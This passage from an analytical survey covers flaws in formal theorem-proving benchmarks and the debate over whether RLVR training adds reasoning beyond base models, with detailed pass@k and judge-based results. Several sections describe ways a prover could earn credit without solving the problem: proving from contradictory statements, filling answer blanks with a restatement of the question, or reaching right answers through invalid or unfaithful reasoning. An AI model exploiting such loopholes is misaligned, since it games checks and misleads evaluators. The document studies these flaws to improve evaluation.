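The last condition causes the most trouble in benchmarks. The kernel certifies a proof of the formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement correctly expresses the original problem.

Some mismatches come from Lean's arithmetic. To keep every expression defined, Lean makes 2 − 3 equal to 0 in the natural numbers and makes division by zero equal to 0. The identity (n − 1) + 1 = n is true for every integer, but it fails in Lean for the natural number 0, because 0 − 1 = 0 and 0 + 1 = 1. Other mismatches are ordinary translation mistakes, such as a missing bracket or a forgotten assumption. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a benchmark of research problems, also documents errors that were already in the mathematical literature, and attributes some of them to typos that spread as authors repeated one another.

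A wrong statement can be impossible to prove. One problem in the benchmark ProverBench is about integer solutions to x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. If u = y − 2x, the equation becomes u² − 3x² = 1, whose solutions come from u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. The source has x and u swapped in this formula. The Lean version has the same mistake and also omits the definition of u, so the formula would have to hold for every u and n. It fails for x = 0, y = 1, u = 0 and n = 0, where it becomes 0 = 1.

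An incorrect formal statement can also be far too easy to prove. A problem in CombiBench, a combinatorics benchmark, assumed that N was the smallest period of a word. An early Lean version assumed that no number below N was a period, but its definition made 0 a period of every word. The assumptions therefore contradicted each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover could reach the conclusion without doing any combinatorics.

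Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks, with about 10,000 problems, many of them duplicates. The checks raised 4,833 warnings and proved that 398 of them were real faults, for example by finding a counterexample. Over half of the 398 were in ProverBench, mostly because of added axioms or unfinished proofs, so the total is a poor guide to the typical benchmark. In FormalMath, the largest of the five, the checks proved 141 faults among 5,560 problems. These are minimum figures, since the checks can't detect a statement that is true and provable but expresses the wrong problem.

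Such faults can lower or raise scores. The researchers corrected 20 unprovable statements and tested two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected statements and the other solved two. Strengthening statements that were too weak in ProofNet, a benchmark of university mathematics, lowered scores. In a benchmark with both kinds of fault, the effects partly cancel, and neither can be detected from the overall score.

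#### Who checks the statement

Comparing a formal statement with its problem takes mathematical care, and even the audit contains an error. Ammanamanchi and colleagues criticize a ProofNet linear algebra exercise because its Lean version omits the assumption that a space is finite-dimensional, which they say the result needs. But the result holds in any dimension given the axiom of choice, one of Lean's three standard axioms, so the Lean version is a valid generalization.

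Language models cannot yet replace human checkers for this task. When the same researchers asked GPT-5.2 to look for mismatches in 92 problems with known labels, it found 91% of them, but only 24% of the mismatches it reported were real.

An unexpectedly easy proof sometimes shows that a formal statement is flawed. Harmonic's system Aristotle proved a formal version of a problem by Paul Erdős, number 124 in an online collection. The formal version was weaker than the problem Erdős had intended, which nobody had noticed until the trivial proof appeared.

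Another way to catch mistakes is to have two people formalize the same problem separately. The LessWrong post *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* presents an AI-written Lean proof of a conjecture that a commenter had already formalized independently. A little extra code turned the AI's proof into a proof of the commenter's version. Two people are unlikely to make the same typing error, though they can still misread a problem in the same way.

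Checking statements is much less work than marking solutions. A statement is usually a few lines long, and one check covers every attempt at the problem. For the 30 AIME problems, people would have to read 30 statements instead of up to 30,720 solutions.

### Problems that ask for a value

A theorem needs a conclusion, so a question like "What is x?" doesn't translate directly into Lean. One option is to put the answer in the statement. A question from the 2021 American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) gives the equation

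2 + 1/(1 + 1/(2 + 2/(3 + x))) = 144/53

and asks for x. In miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 problems from competitions and textbooks, the Lean statement is that x = 3/4. A contestant has to find the value and need not prove anything, while the prover has to prove the value and need not find it.

The other option is to leave the answer blank for the prover to fill in. The competition version of miniF2F in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) does this. For multiple-choice questions, the Lean statement includes the choices, and the prover gets credit only if it selects one and proves it right.

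Open blanks have a loophole of their own. Problem A2 of the 2025 Putnam asks for the largest a and smallest b such that

a·x(π − x) ≤ sin x ≤ b·x(π − x)

for every x from 0 to π. The answers are a = 1/π and b = 4/π². But a prover could fill the first blank with "the largest number a for which the left inequality always holds", written in Lean's notation. This is true, and the proof is easy because it requires no calculation of the value. The kernel will accept it, although any teacher would reject it as a restatement of the question.

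Benchmark designers can prevent this by restricting the answer's form, for example to a fraction or an expression built from a short list of functions. When that is impractical, a person or a language model still has to judge whether the answer is explicit enough.

Problems that ask for an object instead of a value are safer against answers that only restate the question, if any object with the required properties is a full solution. *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, the website of a harder benchmark called lean-eval, lists one such problem about the six-dimensional sphere. The prover has to supply a set of complex coordinate charts, which restating the question would not produce, and prove that the charts fit together smoothly in the complex sense.

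### Tactics and the chain of thought

Provers often reason in ordinary language before they write Lean code, but Lean's kernel checks only the code. Suppose a model has to prove that a² + b² ≥ 2ab. It writes that squares are always larger than products, which is false, and then calls the `nlinarith` tactic. The tactic finds the standard argument, that (a − b)² can't be negative, and Lean accepts the proof. The model gets full credit even though its stated reason was wrong.

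Formal pass@k is therefore a joint metric for the Lean proof but not for the chain of thought. This limitation does not matter to a mathematician who wants to know whether a theorem is true, but it matters a great deal to a researcher who wants to know whether a model reasons well, especially when a single tactic proves the whole theorem.

According to Ospanov and colleagues, the first provers based on language models depended heavily on such tactics. One of them, Goedel-Prover, wrote proofs of at most about ten lines for miniF2F. A later model, Kimina-Prover, wrote proofs of several hundred lines. In a long proof the model usually has to choose the intermediate claims, and the kernel checks that each one follows, so the Lean code contains much more of the reasoning. The code may still differ from what the model wrote beforehand. A benchmark could measure the tactics' contribution by running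 them without a model and reporting how many problems they solve.

### miniF2F

Ospanov and colleagues compared every miniF2F statement with its original problem and corrected more than 300 of the 488. Sixteen statements were impossible to prove, including 13 of the 244 in the test set. A prover could therefore legitimately score at most 94.7% on that version of the test set. A higher score would suggest that the evaluation used a corrected version or that the prover exploited a loophole.

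Far more of the statements were too easy because they left out part of the problem, added a helpful assumption or, in 81 cases, changed the goal so much that Ospanov and colleagues called them excessively simplified. The table shows the test scores of three provers, with 32 attempts per problem.

| Prover | Original | Corrected, answers supplied | Corrected, competition version |
|---|---|---|---|
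| Goedel-V2 | 82.0% | 74.2% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 73.4% | 68.1% | 64.4% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | 65.2% | 59.0% | 57.0% |

Correcting the statements lowered these scores by 5 to 8 points. Requiring the provers to find the answers lowered them by only another 2 to 4 points, perhaps because many of the questions offer five choices. The scores are from 2025 and cover small open models, so they are better evidence about the benchmark than about what provers can do now.

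Newer scores on miniF2F are hard to compare. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list five widely used versions, with different corrections, and papers often don't specify which one they used.

#### When a model writes the statement too

Ospanov and colleagues also tested a full pipeline, in which one model translated each problem into Lean and another proved the resulting theorem. People then compared each proved theorem with the competition problem and gave no credit if the theorem was far easier. These are the test results for the best pair of models, Kimina's translator with Goedel-V2.

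| Version of miniF2F | Lean accepted a proof | Accepted and not far easier than the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.5% | 49.2% |
| Corrected, answers supplied | 74.2% | 69.7% |
| Corrected, competition version | 65.6% | 61.5% |

On the original version of the benchmark, more than a third of the accepted proofs were of excessively simplified theorems. The share falls to about 6% on both corrected versions, so the benchmark itself seems to have caused most of the problem. Its English wording was often simplified too.

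An automatic judge can also mislead at the translation step. A language model rated another translator, Herald, about 97% accurate, while human experts put its accuracy at about 66%. Both figures come from runs with 128 translations per problem, of which the experts read only the first one that Lean could process. With a single translation per problem, the automatic judge was stricter than the experts in three of the four comparisons for Herald. The gap at 128 translations probably arises because one false approval is enough to count a problem as translated, the same effect that inflates CoT-Pass@K at large K.

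### PutnamBench and lean-eval

PutnamBench consists of past problems from the Putnam mathematics competition. When it launched in July 2024, Tsoukalas (2024), one of its creators, announced that existing methods had solved only 1 of its 640 Lean problems. The creators had cross-checked the problem statements but expected some errors to remain. They published no proofs, to keep solutions out of training data.

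Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* describes an agent that had solved all 672 problems, the benchmark's new total, by August 2026. On average, it took about six hours and $74 per problem and used about 18 lemmas per proof. The most expensive proof cost $1,469. At the average price, the full run cost about $50,000, so the perfect score reflects performance with a large budget rather than in a single quick attempt.

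A perfect score also means that every statement in the set is provable, so the set can't contain any of the impossible problems that lowered scores on miniF2F. Some statements could still be easier than the Putnam problems they represent.

The lean-eval benchmark, from 2026, is much harder. According to *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, its problems should be hard but usually not open, and should preferably have a published proof in ordinary language. Reviewers check each new statement, and the comparator program checks each submitted solution. The benchmark's creator generally dropped a problem if Aristotle could solve it in a single query, which puts Aristotle at a disadvantage on the leaderboard.

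In late November 2026, Axiom Prover led the leaderboard with 264 solved problems. These included the classification of the 230 symmetry groups of crystals and the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, a recent theorem by Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl about sets that contain a line segment in every direction. At launch, the benchmark was meant to consist mostly of problems that public models could not solve.

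Participants submit finished proofs and can make as many attempts as they like, so the number of solved problems isn't a pass@k score. It is also weak evidence that a system can discover proofs. If a published proof exists, the prover may have had access to it and only needed to translate it into Lean and fill in the details. That is still difficult, and the result is certainly valid, but it takes a different skill from finding the argument.

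### Formal and informal proofs of the same problems

The 2025 Putnam allows a rough comparison between formal and ordinary proofs. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that the company's prover had formal proofs of 8 of the 12 problems by the end of the competition and solved the other four over the following days. The open DeepSeek model that scored 86% on the same competition wrote ordinary proofs. These are different systems with different budgets, and the 86% includes partial credit, which Lean does not give. A better test would give one model the same problems and the same number of tokens in both formats.

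Some of the difference comes from Lean. Axiom Math (2026) lists problems that were easy for people but laborious to formalize, with calculus as the main example. The list includes problem A2, which involves sin x. A person can simply state that a function is increasing, but a Lean proof needs a derivative, its sign on an interval and often several lemmas about both. For problem A1, the prover took 110 minutes and used 7 million tokens to produce 652 lines of code.

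The difficulty also depends on what the library contains. When ProofNet came out, Mathlib had no definition of a perfect set (a closed set with no isolated points), so the benchmark spelled one out. A later version uses Mathlib's new definition, which comes with many lemmas. The two versions are mathematically the same problem, but in Lean a prover can't use those lemmas with the older version until it has proved that the definitions agree.

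A model can get a low formal score because it can't do the mathematics, or because it can do the mathematics but can't express it in Lean. An ordinary proof avoids the second problem but needs a judge.

### Certified and understood

In November 2026, an AI system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a problem in quantum computing that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that the conjecture concerns polynomials of degree d in yes-or-no variables, with values between 0 and 1. If such a polynomial varies by a fixed amount overall, at least one variable must have an influence on it that is not too small compared with 1/d. It follows that, on most inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question with vastly fewer queries than an ordinary computer needs.

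The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture had already had one false proof, a 19-page paper that Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein posted in 2019. In *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, Aaronson described the paper as approachable and clear before he had studied it carefully and before an error was found in the argument.

The 2026 proof had the opposite strengths. It came from a system at Physical Superintelligence, a startup, running an Anthropic model. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) reports that two independent implementations of Lean accepted the four main theorems in the published files, with no gaps or added axioms. According to the documentation, human readers must confirm that the Lean statement matches the published conjecture. The accompanying article was not machine-checked, and one of the theorems depends on another group's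 result that nobody formalized. Such a result can appear in a Lean theorem as an assumption, like hx in the first example. `#print axioms` would not list it, so readers have to look for it in the statement.

UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem* reports that Aaronson accepted the proof without fully understanding it. Aaronson pointed to the Lean formalization, which established that the theorem was true, and to the researchers who had studied the proof and explained why it was true. Those who read the proof included four Stanford researchers who had proved a special case that August.

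A proof can be machine-checked weeks before people understand it. OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026 with a Lean certificate, but Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Podcast about the Topic* and other posts on the same blog that apparently no human had yet understood it. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz found the written version almost unreadable. She spent the next few weeks studying the proof with colleagues and GPT-6 Astra, and by the end of the month was giving talks about its central idea, a new way of constructing codes.

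For the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, the second step may take much longer. Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove it in November 2026. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the length of the Lean code as 17.4 million lines. Reading it at one line per second, without breaks, would take 201 days. Checking that the code proves the right theorem requires reading only the statement, the definitions behind it and the list of axioms.

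## Base models against trained models when reasoning is checked

One view is that RLVR makes correct answers more frequent but adds no reasoning that the base model lacked. The opposing view is that RLVR does add valid reasoning, and that pass@k hides this by giving base models credit for correct answers they reached by luck.

### Base models overtake trained models at large k

The dispute began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on several mathematics benchmarks. The trained models were ahead at small k, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. One trained model, DAPO-Qwen-32B, had been trained by other researchers from Qwen2.5-32B on about 17,000 problems. On AIME 2024, it led its base model by nearly 30 points at small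 k but fell behind as k increased.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Pass@1 nearly tripled, while pass@256 fell by 5.2 points, or about 43 problems. Most of the fall came after step 150, when pass@1 was rising only slowly. By step 450 the model had gone through its training problems about 29 times, so overtraining may partly explain the fall. However, when Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, three of them scored slightly above the base model at k = 256 on the same test.

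On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 questions, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. If neither model had an advantage, the same model would solve all four of the questions on which they differed one time in eight by chance, so this result alone is weak evidence of a difference.

Yue and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is how poorly a model predicts a text, averaged over its tokens. For two AIME problems, the trained model's responses had about as low a perplexity under the base model as the base model's own most typical responses. From this and the subset result, they concluded that the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model.

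However, an average over tokens can hide a few decisive ones. If a base model gives five tokens in a 1,000-token response a hundredth of the trained model's probability, and the two models agree on the rest, the base model's perplexity is only about 2% higher, but it is ten billion times less likely to write that response. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) suggests that a small share of tokens does have a large effect on accuracy. When a trained model supplied 4.5% of the tokens in a base model's responses to AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 12.5% to 23.1%, matching the trained model's, although the experiment checked only the answers and not the reasoning.

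### Hand checks on the hardest questions

Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions to check whether the models had reached correct answers by luck. For each model, they chose questions that it answered correctly at least once but in fewer than 5% of attempts, and they looked for at least one valid chain of thought.

| Benchmark | Model | Questions | With a valid chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Base | 25 | 24 |
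| GSM8K | Trained | 25 | 23 |
| AIME 2024 | Base | 6, after one exclusion | 5 |
| AIME 2024 | Trained | 6 | 4 |

The base model's result of 5 of 6 excludes a seventh AIME question because the solution skipped steps and could not be judged valid or invalid. Including it would make the result 5 of 7 or 6 of 7. Either is close to the trained model's 4 of 6, so the exclusion hardly matters to the comparison. The small sample matters more, because with 5 successes in 6, the 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from about 36% to nearly 100%.

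The AIME check also covered only questions that are hard to guess. Yue and colleagues first had the base model answer without a chain of thought, and removed any question it got right occasionally but less than 5% of the time. The base model still overtook the trained model on the remaining 18 of the 30 questions, which is evidence that guessing does not explain the whole result. But the filter catches only answers the model can guess directly. It can miss a flawed argument that happens to lead to the right number, as in the rhombus solution. The result of 5 in 6 also can't be applied to the 12 excluded questions, where lucky answers are more likely.

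Another problem is that each model was tested on its own hardest questions. If training turns a question the model rarely solves into one it usually solves, that question is no longer in the trained model's sample, so the check doesn't measure the improvement.

The standard for a valid chain was fairly generous too. One of the two base-model solutions that Yue and colleagues print as correct is for a problem about 900 residents who own up to four kinds of item. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then subtracts 805 instead of 905, so the errors cancel and the final answer, 73, is correct. A teacher might forgive the slips because the method is sound, but a judge told to check computational accuracy should reject the solution.

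### The same models with a judge

Wen and colleagues compared the trained model DAPO-Qwen-32B with its base model, Qwen2.5-32B, on five mathematics benchmarks, using both pass@K and CoT-Pass@K. When only answers were scored, they too found the base model catching up as K increased. But when the judge also checked the reasoning, the trained model led on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024.

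They also published counts for each question from the run with the larger judge, gpt-oss-120b. Each model made 1,024 attempts per question, and the judge approved solutions by majority vote. Adding up the counts gives these totals:

| | 2024, base | 2024, trained | 2025, base | 2025, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with a right answer | 8.7% | 50.9% | 3.6% | 36.0% |
| Attempts with a right answer and approved reasoning | 5.6% | 29.8% | 1.8% | 29.9% |
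| Questions with a right answer | 26 | 27 | 23 | 26 |
| Questions with an approved solution | 15 | 23 | 9 | 23 |

The last two rows show pass@1024 and CoT-Pass@1024 as numbers of questions out of 30. When only answers are checked, the models are one question apart on the 2024 exam and three apart on the 2025 exam. The gaps grow to 8 and 14 when reasoning is checked too.

The subset relation that Yue and colleagues found is also reversed. The trained model had an approved solution to every question for which the base model had one. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, but if neither model had an advantage, there would be only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of the same model coming out ahead on all 14 questions where they differ.

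These counts also help explain why the hand checks found so little difference between the models. On AIME 2024, the 32B base model answered 17 questions correctly in fewer than 5% of attempts, and the judge approved at least one solution for 7 of them. The trained model had 5 such questions, and the judge approved at least one solution for 2 of them. Both rates are about 40%, although the trained model had approved solutions to eight more questions on the whole exam. On AIME 2025, the rates differed, at 5 of 18 for the base model and 5 of 8 for the trained model.

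### How far luck goes in 1,024 attempts

A program that picked one of the thousand possible AIME answers at random 1,024 times would hit the right one at least once with probability

1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 64%.

On average, it would therefore "solve" about 19 of the 30 questions at k = 1,024, as many as the trained 7B model solved in Yue and colleagues' comparison. Language models don't guess evenly, but the calculation shows how little one right answer in 1,024 attempts means on this exam. It also suggests why large k can favour a base model. A model whose wrong answers vary widely is more likely to reach the right answer by chance than one that keeps repeating the same wrong answer.

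On each of six AIME 2025 questions, the base model had one right answer in 1,024 attempts, about what random guessing would produce. The judge approved none of these six solutions. Wen and colleagues print two of them. In one, the model has to find the area of a heptagon and adds 468/17, 312/5, 144 and 288. The sum is about 522, but the model writes 588, which is the right answer. In the other, it writes a computer program and states that the output is 259, which is also right. But the program solves the wrong equation and covers only one period of a repeating function, so 259 does not follow from it.

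Trained models can also reach correct answers through invalid reasoning. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) gives three cases from a comparison between Mathstral-7B and a trained version of it. On one AIME 2026 question, only the trained model found the answer, and the solution printed in the paper is valid. On an AIME 2025 question, again only the trained model found the answer, but the printed solution uses wrong logic. On another AIME 2026 question, the base model found the answer in six of 4,096 attempts and the trained model never did. That gave the base model a pass@1024 above 80%, but all six solutions were invalid. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common each kind is.

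Luck doesn't explain all the correct answers whose reasoning the judge rejected. On Problem 9 of the 2025 AIME I, the base model gave the right answer 160 times and the trained model 154 times. The judge approved 136 of the trained model's solutions and none of the base model's. With 160 right answers, the base model must have had a systematic way of reaching the number, such as a flawed method that happens to work. The judge could also have wrongly rejected the base model's solutions, but it didn't reject every solution to this problem.

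### Whether the judge could have created the gap

Two biases could favour the trained model because its solutions are much longer. On the training problems, the median approved solution was 2,266 tokens for the trained model and 862 for the base model. A judge that penalizes omissions may reject a short solution that a mathematician would accept. Judges also often overlook errors in long solutions, as the tests with planted errors showed.

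Errors in the trained model's solutions also seem harder to judge. On AIME 2025, the 8B judge's verdicts under its strictest and most lenient voting rules correlated at 0.78 for the base model's solutions but only 0.54 for the trained model's. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the trained model making fewer and subtler errors. If so, false approvals are more likely for the trained model.

The counts give a rough test of how much such errors could matter. Suppose the trained model gets credit for a question only if the judge approved at least ten of its solutions, while the base model still needs only one. The trained model still leads, but by less, with 20 questions to 15 on the 2024 exam and 16 to 9 on the 2025 exam.

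On three of those 20 questions from 2024, the judge approved only 3% to 5% of the trained model's solutions with the right answer, which could be just the judge's false approval rate. Without those three questions, the lead is 17 to 15, so the AIME 2024 result depends a good deal on the judge. The AIME 2025 result is more reliable, because the judge approved more than 40% of the solutions with the right answer on each of the trained model's 16 questions.

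The strongest evidence comes from seven AIME 2025 questions on which the judge approved more than 100 of the trained model's solutions and none of the base model's. The base model reached the right answer in only 193 solutions across these seven questions. Mathematicians could read all 193, and a sample of the trained model's approved solutions, in far less time than it took to mark the Open Proof Corpus. If even one of the 193 were valid, the base model would deserve credit at K = 1,024 for the question it solved.

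### Where the gap disappears

The trained model had a clear lead on only two of the five benchmarks. On MATH-500 and on AMC23, which comes from another American competition, the two models differed little at large K even when the reasoning was checked. Wen and colleagues suggest that the base model can solve these questions given enough attempts because they are easy, or that it saw them during pretraining. They can't tell which, because Qwen2.5's training data is not public.

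Contamination may also have helped the base model on AIME 2024. It could not have memorized solutions to the 2025 exam, which appeared after its training data ended. The base model had approved solutions to 15 questions on the 2024 exam and 9 on the 2025 exam, while the trained model had them for 23 on each. The base model's lower count in 2025 fits contamination, although the 2025 questions may also have suited it less well.

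The trained model showed no improvement on the Minerva benchmark, which contains many physics questions with free-form answers. Wen and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch with the training data, which consisted of mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Their explanation is plausible, but the result fits poorly with the view that base models catch up through lucky answers. A free-form answer is harder to guess than a whole number below 1,000, so pass@k should be more reliable on Minerva. Yet Yue and colleagues found a 32B base model about 9 points ahead of its trained version on that benchmark at k = 128. They found the same pattern in code generation, where a guess rarely passes every test.

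Results on a newer exam are inconclusive. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared a base model with three trained versions on AIME 2026, which is too recent for most contamination. With 32 attempts per question (k = 32), the base model solved 11 of the 30 questions, while the trained models solved 11, 9 and 8. Random guessing would solve about one of the 30, so luck is a poor explanation for these scores. But differences of two or three questions are small, and nobody checked the reasoning.

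### Models that already reason at length

All these comparisons start from ordinary base models, but many developers apply RLVR to a model that has already learned to write long chains of thought, often through distillation, which trains it to imitate a stronger model's solutions. Wen and colleagues tested one such case, comparing Skywork-OR1-Math-7B with the distilled model it came from. RLVR raised accuracy on a single attempt, but at large K there was no distinct gap between the two models on AIME 2024 or AIME 2025, even when the reasoning was checked. Wen and colleagues suspect that the distilled model had already learned most of what it could from rewards for right answers.

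Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, reached a similar conclusion from twenty released RLVR models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the reasoning models they were trained from. Each model made eight attempts per problem. Yang divided every change in pass@1 into three parts:

- Finishing is the change due to answering before the token limit.
- Reliability is the change due to being right more often after finishing.
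- Reach is the trained model's score on problems that the original model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus the original model's score on problems where the reverse happened.

The subtraction is needed because a model can fail all eight attempts at a problem it sometimes solves. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on each of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. When the original models had enough tokens to finish, most of the gain came from reliability.

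Yang then examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. For 121 of them, the original models had a limit of 16,000 tokens, and the results were as follows:

| Outcome | Problems |
|---|---|
| The original model solved it within 56 more attempts | 87 |
| The difference disappeared when the models tried again | 22 |
| The two answers differed only in form | 9 |
| The trained model had a real advantage in physics | 3 |

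Two of the other 23 problems also held up, for a total of 5 in 144, or 3.5%.

Yang's study also looked at the reasoning on 40 randomly chosen problems that the original model got right in one to four of its eight attempts and the trained model got right more often. A language model read a right solution and a wrong one, without being told which model had written which, and named the step that made the difference. A second reader then searched the original model's other attempts for that step. In 12 cases the solutions differed only in the form of the answer or in the grading. The other 28 yielded 26 decisive steps, all of which appeared somewhere in the original model's attempts. In 17 cases even its wrong solutions contained the step but failed to carry it through.

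This supports Yue and colleagues' position for models that already reason at length. The original model could sometimes solve the 40 problems, so its right solutions were likely to contain the decisive step. The 144 problems are a better test of new abilities, but the main physics set left out problems that another reasoning model never solved, which limits the reach that could be measured. Results were similar on a harder, unfiltered set of 671 physics problems, where reach was at most 1.8 points.

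### Whether one valid solution shows an ability

Yue and colleagues treat a problem as within a model's abilities if any of its k attempts succeeds. They acknowledge that with an astronomically large k, even random tokens would produce a valid solution, but argue that 128 or 1,024 attempts is realistic. The boundary of a model's abilities therefore depends on the choice of k. Because a language model gives almost every text some probability, however small, there is little information in the claim that a valid solution already exists in the base model unless the solution's probability is also given.

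On Problem 10 of the 2024 AIME II, the judge approved one of the base model's 1,024 attempts and 522 of the trained model's. CoT-Pass@1024 gives both models full credit. However, a majority vote would find the correct answer with the trained model and almost certainly miss it with the base model, which reached that answer only four times.

Finding no valid solution in 1,024 attempts doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem either. A model with a success rate of 1 in 1,024 has about a 37% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row. It would need a success rate of about 0.3% to have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. With more attempts, the base model might therefore solve some of the 14 questions that separate the models on AIME 2025, just as most of Yang's 144 problems were solved with more attempts. But on the heptagon problem, the judge approved 978 of the trained model's 1,024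 solutions. Even if the base model's true rate were 0.3%, training would have raised it more than 300-fold. Whether that counts as a new ability or better use of an old one depends partly on how ability is defined.

A chain of thought can also be valid without being faithful. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that RLVR does not in general make a model's answers depend more on its chain of thought.

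### How both findings can hold

A controlled experiment suggests that the effect depends on how well pretraining covered the problems. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained very small models from scratch on artificial word problems, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. A program compared each solution with the correct steps and counted it only if every step and the answer matched. Their pass@128 is therefore a joint metric that needs no language model judge.

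The models saw problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations in pretraining. On new problems of that size, RLVR raised pass@1 but never pass@128, the pattern Yue and colleagues describe. On longer problems, pass@128 rose by up to 42 points when RLVR used problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the pretraining range. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard worked less reliably.

The researchers conclude that the two sides studied different parts of the difficulty range. This fits the mathematics results fairly well, because pretraining may cover MATH-500 and AMC23 well and AIME 2025 less well. The models had only 100 million parameters, though, and arithmetic word problems are far narrower than competition mathematics.

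Training can also add some solutions while losing others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. Some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number that it had solved became unsolved, so pass@256 fell. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

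*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) offers an explanation for the losses. RLVR usually samples a group of attempts at each problem, often eight. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight has a 92% chance (0.99⁸) of containing no correct answer, which leaves the algorithm nothing to reinforce. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems make the model's responses less varied, and the rare correct solution can disappear before training rewards it.

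These last two studies checked only answers, so some of the solutions that disappeared may have been lucky guesses. Losing those would lower pass@256 without any loss of reasoning. But if the model lost its only valid solution to a problem, CoT-Pass@256 would fall too.

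## Comparisons in code and formal proof, where guessing rarely works

If base models catch up at large k only because wrong reasoning sometimes produces the right answer, they should not catch up on tasks where a lucky guess can't pass the check. Code and formal proof nearly meet this condition, because a random program almost never passes a set of tests and Lean rejects invalid proofs.

### Starting models that catch up in code

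Yue and colleagues compared two RLVR-trained coding models with their starting models, neither of which was a plain base model. CodeR1-Zero-Qwen2.5-7B started as an instruction-tuned Qwen model and trained for 832 steps on about 12,000 programming problems. DeepCoder-14B started as a model distilled from DeepSeek R1. On LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated benchmark of competition programming problems, the trained models led at small k, and the starting models overtook them as k grew. The smaller pair showed the same trend on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of short programming tasks.

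Yue and colleagues list which problems the smaller pair of models solved in a stretch of about 50 from LiveCodeBench. The starting model solved 23 and the trained model 20. The trained model failed four problems that the starting model solved, and solved one that the starting model failed. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance more than a third of the time, so the pass@k curves are better evidence than this list.

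### A lead that lasts

Wen and colleagues found the opposite with other models. AceReason-Nemotron-7B stayed ahead of the model it was trained from, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on most of six LiveCodeBench versions, with K up to 1,024. Skywork-OR1-7B, trained from the same model, also kept its lead on version 6. At large K, Skywork led its starting model only on the medium and hard problems.

Distillation can't explain the disagreement by itself, because DeepCoder also started from a distilled model and still lost its lead. Difficulty matters within the Skywork comparison, since training can't add much on problems the starting model already solves, but it is a weaker explanation for the difference between the studies. Both used LiveCodeBench, and CodeR1's starting model, which had not learned to reason at length, should have had plenty of room to improve.

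The remaining explanation is the training recipe, which Wen and colleagues favour. More training alone probably isn't the explanation, because pass@256 kept falling in Yue and colleagues' longer mathematics run. A proper test would be to train the same starting model with each recipe.

Skywork's mathematics model had no distinct lead at large K even on CoT-Pass@K, so lucky answers don't explain why its results differ between code and mathematics. Wen and colleagues suggest that the distilled model had little left to learn from answer rewards in mathematics but could still learn from feedback on whether its programs ran correctly.

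### Wrong programs that pass the tests

Both studies treat passing the tests as reliable evidence that a program is correct. That is reasonable for ruling out blind guesses, but less so for nearly correct programs. A program that gives the right output for 95% of inputs passes 20 independent tests 36% of the time, and 100 tests 0.6% of the time. With hundreds of attempts, one such program could easily pass. An algorithm that fails only on an unusual input has the same kind of flaw as a mathematical solution that divides by x without checking whether x is zero.

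Good test sets include unusual inputs for this reason, and HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add tests to older benchmarks. CodeR1's starting model caught up on those too. Blind luck is therefore a poor explanation for why the starting models caught up in code, though nearly correct programs may account for part of it. Reading the programs that passed only once or twice in many attempts would help show how much.

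### Lean proofs before and after GRPO

Formal proof allows a cleaner test. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) started with DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a model that had learned to write Lean proofs by imitation. They trained it with GRPO on 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each, and tested it on 200 others. Training clearly raised pass@k for k up to 16, but at larger k, up to 512, the trained model did worse than the starting model.

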